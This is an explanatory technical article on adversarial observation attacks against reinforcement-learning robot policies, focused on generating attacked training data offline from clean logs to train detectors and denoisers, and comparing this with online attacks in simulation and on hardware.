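# Generating adversarial training data offline from a pretrained robot policy

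## Observation attacks and the two ways of collecting adversarial data

Many robots run on a policy, a function (now usually a neural network) that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the robot or a simulation of it tries different actions and an algorithm adjusts the network to favor those that earn higher scores. Policies trained this way have a well-documented vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in the sensor readings, which can make a robot that normally walks well fall over even though its body and the ground haven't changed.

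Defences against such changes usually have to learn from examples of them. An engineer can collect these examples by attacking the robot while it moves, or by recording it in normal operation and later computing how an attacker would have altered each reading. The second method never moves the robot under attack, which is a large advantage when the robot is expensive or can hurt someone. However, the recordings may not contain everything a defence needs to learn.

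### A simulated walker and its policy

Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning, is a convenient example. It simulates a two-legged robot that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. Six hinges connect its seven body parts. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the policy receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six hinges, and nine velocities. The policy then outputs an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each hinge. The simulator computes the body's next movement, and the cycle repeats for up to 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

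The observation differs from the state, which is the robot's full physical situation. For example, the walker's observation omits its horizontal position by default, which encourages the policy to walk the same way wherever it is. Many papers use the letter s for both. The difference matters when an attacker is involved, because they can change the observation without changing the state.

After each step the walker earns a reward. It gets 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), so a fall forfeits all the reward the walker would have earned in the remaining time. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest discounted total,

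r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A second learned function often accompanies the policy. The critic, or Q-function, estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then goes on obeying its policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook definition:

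Q(s, a) = expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, starting from state s with action a.

A critic estimates how good each action is, so engineers use it to improve policies, and an attacker can use it to find bad actions. Some training algorithms, such as TD3, produce such a critic, but with others, such as PPO, one must be fitted separately. Fitting it requires only data from unattacked runs.

A pretrained policy is one whose training has finished and whose parameters no longer change. The attacks below start from such a policy.

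### What an observation attack changes

The usual formal description comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. To this they added an adversary, written ν, which takes in the true state and returns a false one. They named the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. One step of it runs as follows:

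1. The robot is in the true state sₜ.
2. The adversary replaces the observation with ν(sₜ), which has to lie in a set B(sₜ) of permitted values around the truth.
3. The policy chooses an action aₜ from π(· | ν(sₜ)), as if the false observation were correct.
4. The world moves to the next state sₜ₊₁ according to p(· | sₜ, aₜ), that is, from the true state and the action the robot actually took.

In most papers the permitted set is B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε}. The norm ‖ŝ − s‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so each of the walker's 17 numbers may change by at most ε, the attack budget. Applied to the walker's raw readings, a budget of 0.1 would permit an error of 10 centimetres in torso height, about 6 degrees in each joint angle and 0.1 metres per second in forward speed. The same ε can therefore be large for one sensor and small for another, unless the engineer first rescales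 the readings to a common range.

Suppose the walker's torso is tipping forward by 0.1 radians and the adversary reports it as vertical. The policy then sends torques suited to an upright walker, so the torso tips further, and the next step starts from that worse position with another false reading. The attack affects the body only through the robot's own actions, but the errors can accumulate. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a TD3 walker that normally scored about 4,700 points per episode scored between 187 and 762 under four different attacks with a budget of 0.1. The attacker altered the observation only when an estimate of future reward fell below a threshold, a sign that the walker was already vulnerable.

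The "adversary" in an observation attack can be an intruder who intercepts the signal between sensor and policy, or it can be plain measurement error. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the realistic cases. The SA-MDP covers both because it models the errors within the budget that would hurt the robot's performance most. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position. The GPS reading can be off by some distance while the car's true position stays the same, and a route that leaves no margin for the error may run into a wall.

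Observation attacks are easy to confuse with two related ideas. The usual model of noisy sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, gives every reading a fixed probability, so it cannot represent an adversary that deliberately picks the worst reading. Much of the work called "robust reinforcement learning" deals with changes to the physics, such as a heavier limb or a more slippery floor, while the robot's observations remain accurate. Defences against these physical changes may not help against false readings.

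Zhang and colleagues also assumed in their analysis that ν is a fixed function of the current state, so the same state always produces the same false observation. Many published attacks fit this description. They need only the current observation and a frozen network, so an engineer can run them equally well on recorded or live observations.

The budget excludes some attacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that see through a camera, and argued that changes within an ε-ball barely alter what an image means. In a driving simulator, a budget of 15/255 per pixel added visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. Their own attack used a generative image model to remove the pedestrians, and across several environments it cut the reward by more than half, even against existing defences.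 A defence trained on ε-bounded examples has not been trained on such images. The objection is weaker for a robot like the walker, whose observations are physical quantities, because shifting a joint angle by 6 degrees changes what the observation means, if only slightly.

### What the examples are for

One use for attacked observations is to train a filter that processes observations before they reach the policy. Xiong and colleagues built such a filter from two networks. A detector examines the recent sequence of observations and flags the latest one if it looks abnormal. A denoiser then estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on the estimate. Their detector learns only what normal sequences look like, so it can train on ordinary recordings. The denoiser learns to recover the original observation from an attacked one, so it needs training pairs that contain both.

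The other use is to retrain the policy itself to cope with false observations. This method, called adversarial training, comes from image classification and has a mixed record in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that adding attacked states to the training data often made training unstable or did little against strong attacks. They also proved that an SA-MDP may have no single policy that is best in every state. Xiong and colleagues cite that result as one reason to put a filter in front of a good policy instead of retraining it. A filter that intervenes only when the detector raises an alarm also leaves normal performance mostly intact, whereas retraining puts it at risk by changing the policy's behaviour everywhere.

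### Collecting the examples online or offline

Xiong and colleagues distinguish the two ways of collecting data by whether gathering an example involves executing an action in the environment.

At each step of online adversarial sampling, the robot reads its sensors, the attack alters the reading, the policy picks an action based on the false reading, and the motors carry it out. The engineer records what happened, and the next step begins from wherever the robot ended up. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) trains policies directly on episodes recorded this way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) goes further by using a neural network as the attacker, which learns by reinforcement learning to minimize the robot's reward. Training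 alternates between the attacker and the policy. This attacker needs online sampling because it learns from the effects of its false readings on the robot.

Offline generation starts from a clean log, a set of observations recorded while the policy runs without interference. The engineer takes each observation o in the log, applies an attack 𝒜 to it, and stores the result. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues,

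D_adv = {𝒜(o) : o ∈ D_normal}

where D_normal is the clean log and D_adv is the adversarial dataset. The attack may query the policy network many times in order to find a harmful change, since it has to know how the policy would respond. These responses stay on the computer, and no motor receives them. Each altered observation comes with its original, so the pairs that a denoiser needs are there from the start. Xiong and colleagues generated data in this way with two attacks, one that changes the policy's action as much as possible and one that steers it toward actions the critic rates badly. They then tested the finished defence against those two and two others.

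Sampling can be online even in simulation, where no hardware is at risk. For example, it is online if a simulated walker acts on a false observation and the simulator computes the resulting stumble. Online sampling, in a simulator or a laboratory, records the states that the robot reaches because of the attack, whereas offline generation produces false versions of states that the robot visited without being attacked.

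Offline generation still requires running the robot. Someone has to run the policy to record the clean log, and Xiong and colleagues describe their normal dataset as "sampled online". The advantage is that the robot can record this log during normal operation. A delivery robot that has been working for a month has already produced one as a by-product, but a new robot would still have to record it.

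### Three meanings of "offline"

Papers on this subject use "offline" for at least three different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

The first is that the robot never acts under attack. Xiong and colleagues use this meaning, which allows the robot to keep moving throughout training. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method. The robot continues to gather experience as its policy improves, but only "benign" experience, without attacks. The algorithm adds false observations in a separate step, when it fits the policy to a set of desired actions, and no robot acts on them. Liu and colleagues rightly list freedom from attack and the ability to reuse old data as separate features, since one of the methods they compare against never attacks the robot but has to gather new data after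 each policy update.

Offline reinforcement learning, a large field in its own right, has a stricter requirement that training involve no interaction of any kind. As Levine and colleagues define it, the algorithm learns only from a dataset collected once beforehand, and the policy interacts with the environment only after training. Work in this field can sound similar to offline generation but differ from it. For example, Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, enlarge a stored dataset with synthetic examples, but they create these by blending neighbouring recorded states and use adversarial attacks only to test the finished policy.

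| Method | Robot acts under attack in training? | Robot gathers new data as training proceeds? | Attacked observations in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from an attacker that keeps learning |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | No | Yes | Yes, computed against the changing policy |
| Xiong and colleagues (2022) | No | No, except to fit a critic if the policy lacks one | Yes, computed against the pretrained policy |
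| Gao and colleagues (2026) | No | No | No |

Under the remaining meaning, the engineer computes the adversarial dataset once and never refreshes it, which makes it static. The idea is older than its use in robotics. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trained image classifiers partly on examples computed against other, frozen models, and attributed much of the benefit to separating the attack from the model in training. But it rotated those examples with fresh ones computed against the current model. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tried a purely static set, made of the clean data plus ten attacked copies from a frozen model. Under new attacks at a budget of 0.1, a logistic regression trained on that set reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of 55%, against 73% for one whose examples were recomputed throughout training. The static figures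 are averages without a recorded spread, but an 18-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

That comparison labels the recomputed examples "online", although a classifier has no environment to act in. In robotics, the same examples could count as offline if the engineer computed them from a clean log. An engineer can refresh an adversarial dataset without attacking the robot itself by rerunning the attack on the same log whenever the policy changes.

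## How logged observations are turned into an adversarial dataset

An engineer who generates attacks offline solves one small problem for each recorded observation, which is to find the false reading within the attack budget that would do the most harm. The procedure of Xiong and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Run the frozen policy π without any attack and store every observation o. These make up the clean log.
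2. Choose the attack budget ε, which fixes the set B(o) of false observations allowed around each o.
3. For each o, search B(o) for the false observation ô that would harm the policy most.
4. Store the pair (ô, o).
5. Train a denoiser on the pairs, with ô as the input and o as the correct answer.

Only step 1 moves the robot, and it can take a while because the log has to be large. Xiong and colleagues recorded 10,000 trajectories of 1,000 observations each for the simulated walker, which comes to 10 million observations, or about 22 hours of walking. For two robots with larger observations, an ant and a humanoid, they recorded twice as many.

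The searches in step 3 are independent, so a computer can run thousands of them at once. In an attacked run, the attacker can't compute the next false reading until the robot has responded to the last one. Running the searches throughout training still adds time. In *Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024), which did this on a fixed dataset, half a million training iterations took 3.05 hours without the searches, 4.55 hours when the attacks were used to steady the policy, and 5.56 hours when they were used to steady the critic.

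Luu and colleagues avoided step 1 by reusing the replay buffer, the store of past experience that their training algorithm had already built up. This requires no extra runs, but unlike a log from the finished policy, the buffer can contain situations that earlier, less skilled versions of the policy got into. Those situations might even help, since an attacked robot also ends up in awkward positions.

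### Two ways to measure harm

The search needs a number for how harmful each candidate ô would be. The policy-difference attack uses the distance by which ô moves the policy's action. For a deterministic policy such as TD3, which always gives the same action for the same observation, the attack solves

ô = argmax ‖π(o) − π(ô)‖₂, over all ô in B(o),

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance. A PPO policy is stochastic, meaning that it outputs an average action and adds random noise with covariance Σ. For such a policy the attack solves

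ô = argmax (π(o) − π(ô))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(o) − π(ô)), over all ô in B(o),

where π now stands for the average action. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to joints whose torque normally varies little, since a shift of a given size is more unusual there. Zhang and colleagues derived this expression from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the two are equal up to a factor of ½.

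This attack needs only the policy network. Its weakness is that it treats every large change in action as equally harmful, including one that would make the robot walk better.

The critic attack looks instead for the observation that leads to the lowest estimated reward:

ô = argmin Q(o, π(ô)), over all ô in B(o).

The formula uses both the true observation o and the false one ô because the critic has to evaluate the action from the robot's true situation, o, while the policy sees only ô. An early version of the attack mistakenly followed the gradient of Q(ô, π(ô)), and Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected form worked better. A related mistake is to look for the ô with the lowest value V(ô), the reward expected from ô onwards. This finds a situation that would be bad if it were real, such as a torso about to topple, but the policy's reaction to it may do little harm to a walker that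 is upright.

### Searching within the budget

Because the policy is a neural network, neither problem has a solution that an engineer can write down directly. The usual substitute is projected gradient search. The gradient of the harm, ∇ℓ, shows how quickly the harm would rise if each coordinate of ô increased. The search takes a small step in the harmful direction, moves any coordinate that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats:

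ôₖ₊₁ = proj[ôₖ + η · sign(∇ℓ(ôₖ))]

Here η is the step size, proj maps the result back into B(o), and the sign function keeps only the direction of change, so every coordinate moves by η at each step. For the critic attack, the harm ℓ is −Q(o, π(ô)). Nguyen and colleagues took five steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.05, just enough to move a coordinate from its recorded value to the edge of B(o). Luu and colleagues took ten steps.

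If the gradient search for the policy-difference attack starts at the recorded observation, it never moves. At ô = o the action hasn't changed, so the harm is zero, its minimum. The gradient at a smooth minimum is zero, so every step has length zero. The simplest remedy is to start the search from a random point in B(o). Zhang and colleagues started from the recorded observation but added random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and found that this was enough to move the search away from that point.

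Luu and colleagues print an update rule that starts at the clean observation and has no noise term. Implemented as printed, it would return each observation unchanged and fill the adversarial dataset with clean copies. Their code presumably differs, because the attack lowered rewards in their tests.

The critic attack usually has a nonzero gradient at its starting point. But the gradient is zero if the policy already chooses the action that the critic rates highest, and algorithms such as TD3 train the policy to choose that action. A random start is therefore a sensible precaution for both attacks.

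### A worked example

Suppose a policy receives two readings, x and y, and outputs the action a = 4x + y. The log contains the observation o = (0.10, −0.20), for which the action is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. With ε = 0.05, an attacker may report any x between 0.05 and 0.15 and any y between −0.25 and −0.15.

The action increases with both readings, so its lowest and highest values lie at two opposite corners of this square. Suppose also that the critic is Q = −(a − 0.3)², so the best action here is 0.3 and the estimate falls as the action moves away from it.

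| Observation given to the policy | Action | Distance from the original action | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, −0.20), as recorded | 0.20 | 0 | −0.0100 |
| (0.15, −0.15) | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.0225 |
| (0.05, −0.25) | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.1225 |

Both corners move the action by 0.25, so they are equally good for the policy-difference attack. The critic attack uses (0.05, −0.25), where the estimated loss is more than five times as large as at the other corner.

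The random starting point of the gradient search alone decides which of the two tied corners goes into the dataset. The squared change in the action a = 4x + y is (a − 0.20)², and its gradient is 2(a − 0.20) · (4, 1), which is zero at the recorded observation. If the search starts at (0.11, −0.21), where the action is 0.23, both parts of the gradient are positive, and steps of 0.02 lead through (0.13, −0.19) and (0.15, −0.17) to the corner (0.15, −0.15). A start at (0.09, −0.21), where the action is 0.15, leads to the opposite corner.

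A random start can also lead the critic attack to a weaker result. From the recorded observation, the search lowers the critic's estimate by lowering the action, and it reaches the stronger attack at (0.05, −0.25). From a random start at (0.14, −0.16), however, the action is 0.40, already above the best value of 0.3. The estimate there falls as the action rises, so the search ends at the weaker attack, (0.15, −0.15). Running the search from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest estimate reduces this risk.

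With two readings, an engineer could check all four corners. The walker's 17 readings give 131,072 corners for every recorded observation, and because a neural network isn't linear, the worst point may not be at a corner.

### When the critic is wrong

The critic's accuracy limits how well the critic attack works. If the critic in the example wrongly placed the best action at 0.1 instead of 0.3, its estimates at the two corners would swap, and the attack would choose (0.15, −0.15), which does much less real damage.

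A critic can also be roughly right about which actions are good and still give misleading gradients. Zhang and colleagues point to critics whose estimates change sharply when the action changes only slightly, although the true reward does not. Their remedy is to fit a new critic to unattacked runs of the frozen policy by minimizing

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the maximum is over actions â close to a. The sum on the left makes each estimate agree with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The sum on the right penalizes sharp changes, with a weight λ. Fitting such a critic requires a log that contains actions and rewards as well as observations.

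The penalty made a large difference on two of three simulated robots that used a standard PPO policy. An attack with the smoothed critic cut the hopper's reward to 779, compared with 2,757 for a critic fitted without the penalty. The figures for the walker were 914 and 2,225. On the humanoid, the attack with the smoothed critic was weaker, leaving a reward of 1,036 compared with 716. Zhang and colleagues also tried several values of λ and kept the one that lowered the reward most. Choosing λ this way requires attacked runs, so someone who wants to avoid them would have to choose it differently or tune it in a simulator.

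In offline reinforcement learning, a critic is trained on a fixed dataset and can be very inaccurate for actions the dataset doesn't contain. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the attacker collect up to 10,000 extra steps from the running policy, equivalent to ten full walker episodes, to fit a new, smoothed critic. They attacked walkers trained with three algorithms and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The new critic was useful but didn't always produce a stronger attack. Against CQL, it lowered the score from 56 to 14, while the original critic lowered it only to 37. Against TD3+BC, the original critic was slightly more effective, lowering the score to 44, compared with 48 for the new one.

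If the critic is poor, the training pairs are still valid, because each ô lies within the budget and is paired with its true original, but the denoiser learns from milder errors than a competent attacker would cause. Xiong and colleagues limited this risk by also generating data with the policy-difference attack, which doesn't use a critic.

### Attacks that a log cannot supply

Some attacks depend on what happens to the robot after a false reading, and a clean log can't show that.

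A learned adversary is a neural network that trains on runs under attack. It is difficult to train from a clean log alone, because the log contains no such runs. An engineer could still take an adversary already trained in a simulator and apply it to a clean log like any other attack.

The enchanting attack begins with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that would end badly for the robot. The attacker then looks for the false observation that brings the policy's action as close as possible to a*, the first action in the plan:

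ô = argmin ‖π(ô) − a*‖₂, over all ô in B(o).

Xiong and colleagues made a new plan at every step, because the robot never follows the old one exactly. Once a* is known, the search for ô can run on a recorded observation. Finding a* is harder, because the planner has to predict where each candidate sequence would take the robot, and the log records only what followed the actions the policy took. They write that the planning "typically" requires online sampling, and they left both this attack and the learned adversary out of their adversarial dataset.

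In an action perturbation, by contrast, the observation is accurate but the motors don't do what the policy ordered, as when a worn motor delivers 30% less torque than it should. A fixed dataset is of little use here, as Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*. To learn to cope with the worn motor, a policy needs examples of actions that compensate for it, along with the resulting rewards and next states. A healthy robot's log contains no such examples, and Ayabe and colleagues consider collecting them impractical in most cases.

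When an engineer alters a logged observation, the log already contains the correct action, because the robot should act as it would have on the true reading. If the engineer alters a recorded torque instead, the log doesn't contain the correct response.

Even finding the worst fault requires running the robot. Ayabe and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that combines candidate faults into new ones and keeps those that lower the reward most. It scores each candidate by having the robot walk with that fault for multiple episodes.

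### The detector and the denoiser

Xiong and colleagues use a recurrent variational autoencoder for both of their networks. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal data rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. In the variational version, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, and the decoder receives a random sample z from it. The recurrent part, a gated recurrent unit, carries a memory h from one time step to the next, so the network can compare each observation with earlier ones.

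The memory helps because a false reading within the budget can look normal by itself. If the walker's reported torso angle jumps by 0.1 radians between two readings, each angle may be plausible, but the torso would have to rotate at 12.5 radians per second to get from one to the other.

The detector trains on the clean log alone. Written as a quantity to minimize, its loss at time t is

L_det = −E[log p(oₜ | zₜ, h)] + KL(q(zₜ | oₜ, h) ‖ prior)

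where q is the encoder, p is the decoder and E is the average over samples of z. The term with p is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the actual observation a low probability. The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard distribution called the prior. In most variational autoencoders the prior has a fixed mean of zero. Xiong and colleagues let the mean vary with the input, a change they took from an anomaly detector for a robot that feeds people.

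In use, the detector compares each observation oₜ with its reconstruction oₜ′ and raises an alarm if any coordinate differs by more than a threshold:

‖oₜ − oₜ′‖∞ > C

Xiong and colleagues set the threshold C so that the detector missed almost no attacks, then kept false alarms as low as they could within that limit. Counting missed attacks requires attacked observations, so the threshold depends on adversarial data even though the rest of the detector does not.

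The denoiser has nearly the same loss, except that its input ōₜ may be false while the target is always the true observation:

L_den = −E[log p(oₜ | zₜ, h)] + KL(q(zₜ | ōₜ, h) ‖ prior)

The denoiser's training inputs come from both the adversarial dataset and the clean log. The clean inputs train it to leave true observations unchanged, so a false alarm does little harm.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right action. In the worked example, an error of 0.01 in y changes the action by 0.01, but the same error in x changes it by 0.04. The reconstruction error treats the two as equal. Xiong and colleagues therefore add another term, the robustness regularizer, which for a deterministic policy is

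R = ‖π(den(ô)) − π(den(o))‖₂

where den is the denoiser. It measures how much the attack still changes the robot's action after denoising. A denoiser that ignored its input and always gave the same output would bring R to zero, so the regularizer is useful only alongside the reconstruction loss.

For the regularizer, the policy-difference attack targets the denoiser and the policy as a single network. Because the denoiser changes throughout training, the engineer has to keep recomputing these false observations instead of taking them from the stored dataset. Recomputing them still requires no attacked runs, and the policy's parameters stay fixed.

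Luu and colleagues built a simpler denoiser, an ordinary autoencoder with no memory, which sees one observation at a time. They trained it on pairs from the critic attack to minimize the squared error

‖s − D(E(s̃))‖²

where s is the true observation, s̃ the false one, E the encoder and D the decoder. They also tried a variational version, but gave the KL term a weight of only 0.0001. Neither version comes with a detector, so every observation passes through the denoiser, and its errors affect the robot even when nobody is attacking it.

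### Choosing the budget

The budget for the training examples has to be large enough to cover the attacks that the engineer expects, but Luu and colleagues warn that if it is too large, the denoiser may be unable to recover the original observation. This is because two true observations can share a false one whenever no coordinate differs between them by more than 2ε. In the worked example, an attacker could report (0.15, −0.15) when the true observation is either (0.10, −0.20) or (0.20, −0.10). The correct action is 0.20 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. A denoiser that uses only the current reading can't distinguish the two cases, and one trained on squared error will output something in between. A denoiser with a memory may be able to distinguish them using earlier readings, but a larger budget increases the number of true observations that could lie behind each false one.

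No single budget suits every robot. Xiong and colleagues used 0.075 for the hopper, 0.1 for the walker and 0.15 for their other three robots. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the observations before applying the budget, but their budgets still ranged from 0.05 for the walker to 1.5 for a simple robot arm.

The best training budget may also differ from the budget of the attacks that the robot will face. Luu and colleagues tried several values for each robot and kept the best:

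| Robot | Budget in the training examples | Budget in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The training and test budgets match for three of the five robots. For the arm, the training examples were only a quarter as strong as the attacks in the tests. However, Luu and colleagues tried no training budget above 0.25 for the arm, so a larger one might have worked better. An engineer who compares budgets by the defended robot's reward under attack needs attacked runs, even if every training example came from a clean log.

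## What attacking a robot during training costs

A false sensor reading can do physical harm only when the robot carries out the resulting action. The robot carries out such actions throughout online sampling but never during offline generation.

Xiong and colleagues give this danger as their main reason for working offline. They warn that an ant robot flipping over or a humanoid falling could damage a physical machine. Luu and colleagues make the same point more briefly. Liu and colleagues (2023) call online attacks "expensive or prohibitively dangerous" in many applications, and give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system feeds it false images on a real road. All three groups tested their methods only in simulation, so none of them measured the physical danger. Their argument is still plausible, because simulated robots under attack do things that would be dangerous on hardware.

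### Damage to the robot and danger to people

The danger depends partly on what the attack is designed to do. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, the strongest earlier attack they tried cut a simulated ant's score from its normal 5,687 to 268, and the ant more or less stopped moving. Their learned adversary made the ant travel backwards, which brought the score down to −872. The score of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, fell from 7,117 to 489 under the earlier attack and to −660 under the learned one. A robot that runs the wrong way can hit people who thought they were standing clear, whereas one that collapses mostly endangers itself and whatever is underneath it.

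Some attacks target safety directly. In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost for breaking a safety rule as well as a reward for doing the task. The best policy π* earns the highest reward among the policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit κ. Liu and colleagues describe two attacks on such policies. One looks for false observations that maximize the cost, and the other looks for ones that maximize the reward. Because π* already earns as much as any safe policy can, an attack that makes the robot earn more must also push it over the safety limit. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for speed might arrive early because false readings make it drive too fast near pedestrians.

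Liu and colleagues point out that the reward-maximizing attack is hard to notice because the robot still appears to be doing its job well. They also write that attacks designed to lower the reward do little to make these policies unsafe. An engineer protecting a safe policy therefore needs examples of attacks that make a robot break its safety rules, and collecting those examples online requires letting the robot break the rules.

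### Supervision and resets

A simulator can reset a fallen robot instantly, but on hardware someone usually has to stop the motors, check for damage, lift the robot and start again.

If a robot chooses 50 actions per second and falls once every 500 steps while under attack, five million attacked steps would take about 28 hours of movement and include 10,000 falls. At one minute per reset, the resets would take another 167 hours, six times as long as the movement. If one fall in a thousand broke a part, the robot would also need ten repairs. These rates are assumptions, and a small robot that can right itself would do much better. But 500 steps between falls isn't especially pessimistic. The walker that Xiong and colleagues attacked normally earned about 4.7 points per step. At that rate, its scores of 187 to 762 under attack correspond to only 40 to 160 steps, although it may have moved more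 slowly and stayed up longer.

Training against attacks should make falls rarer, but the improvement can come late. Zhang and colleagues tested one of their policies for the hopper, a one-legged robot, at five stages of training. Under an attack with a smoothed critic, the policy scored 716 after a fifth of the training, 631 after two fifths and 1,089 after three fifths. The score rose to 3,181 at four fifths, close to its score without an attack, then fell to 2,244 by the end. A physical hopper would have gone through about three million attacked steps before becoming much harder to knock over.

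### The steps that a learned adversary needs

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the policy and the attacker in turns. The robot is under attack during both kinds of turn, and every turn needs a new batch of runs.

Zhang and colleagues trained the hopper, walker and half-cheetah for 5 million steps each with ATLA and 2 million with ordinary PPO. They trained the ant for 10 million steps with each method. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) report in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that ATLA needs 10 million steps for the first three robots and 20 million for the ant. The difference would make sense if the lower figures leave out the steps spent training the attacker.

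Attacking a robot during training takes many extra steps, partly because the attacker can't easily reuse old data. It learns how one particular policy reacts to false readings, and that policy keeps changing. Nakanishi and colleagues paired a policy that learns from stored experience with an attacker that needs fresh runs. The policy alone needed 0.5 million steps to learn the hopper task, and the pair needed 5.5 million. For the ant, the total rose from 3 million to 13 million. The attacker accounted for 91% of the pair's steps on the hopper and 77% on the ant.

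Nakanishi and colleagues' own method does not train the attacker separately. The attacker gains what the robot loses, so it can choose false readings using the robot's critic with its sign reversed. This brought the training required back down to 0.5 million steps for the hopper and 3 million for the ant. However, the robot still acts on false observations during training. The researchers found that a half-and-half mix of clean and perturbed observations generally worked well, though they perturbed every observation for the half-cheetah. One version uses random noise because searching for the worst reading at every step would take too long. With a half-and-half mix, a physical hopper that chose 50 actions per second would spend about an hour and a half under attack, far less than ATLA requires.

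These figures also describe single training runs. Reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setup and reported the one with median robustness. For the walker, that comes to 105 million attacked steps, or 583 hours at 50 steps per second. An engineer who needs one good policy wouldn't need 21 runs, but a single run might not produce one.

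Computing time is a smaller concern. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, timed several methods on the half-cheetah, with 2 million steps for each:

| Method | Robot acts under attack? | Training time relative to ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ATLA | Yes | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | Yes | 3.9 |
| Smoothness penalty | No | 1.9 |
| Reweighted clean runs | No | 1.4 |

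In PA-ATLA, a later version of ATLA, the attacker learns to pick a harmful action, and a gradient step then finds a matching false observation, much as in the enchanting attack. The attacker has less to learn because the ant's actions have 8 numbers and its observations have 111. But the extra gradient step delays every interaction, and PA-ATLA spent 62% of its training time collecting and processing data from the environment.

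The smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action when the observation changes slightly. It needs no attacked runs, yet it took almost as long as ATLA because it has to calculate how far the action could move within the attack budget. Andam and colleagues' method is the fastest in the table. It uses ordinary training runs to estimate how the policy would do under attack, giving more weight to runs whose actions an attacked policy would likely have taken. The timings depend on how well each method is programmed, but they suggest that avoiding attacked runs saves only a modest amount of computing. The benefit would be larger on a physical robot, where every attacked step risks a fall.

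### Attacking the robot in a simulator

An engineer can avoid the danger of attacking a physical robot by running the attacks in a simulator, as in all the experiments described so far in this section. The case for doing so is strongest when the policy itself came from a simulator, because the engineer can reuse the same program for the attacked runs. Physical danger is then no reason to prefer offline generation, and online sampling also allows the use of learned adversaries, which can't be trained from a clean log.

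The strength of the objection depends on the simulator's accuracy. An attacked robot spends much of its time stumbling, sliding or hitting the ground at odd angles. These movements depend on details of friction and contact that are hard to model, and engineers seldom have recordings of real falls to check the model against. A learned adversary might also exploit an error in the simulator. The policy would then train against a fall that could never happen on the real robot, and might end up less prepared for real falls.

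Sensors are another source of error. Zhang and colleagues link observation attacks to the "reality gap", the tendency of policies that work in simulation to fail on real robots, and name sensor noise as one cause. A log from a physical robot already contains this noise, but a simulator has only the noise its programmers added.

Some tasks have no adequate simulator. Handling cloth or food is difficult to simulate, and so is driving among people who react to the car. An engineer could instead train a model of the environment on recorded data. Nakanishi and colleagues chose not to do this in their own work, noting that such models introduce errors and work poorly in situations that the data doesn't cover. Attacks tend to drive a robot into those situations.

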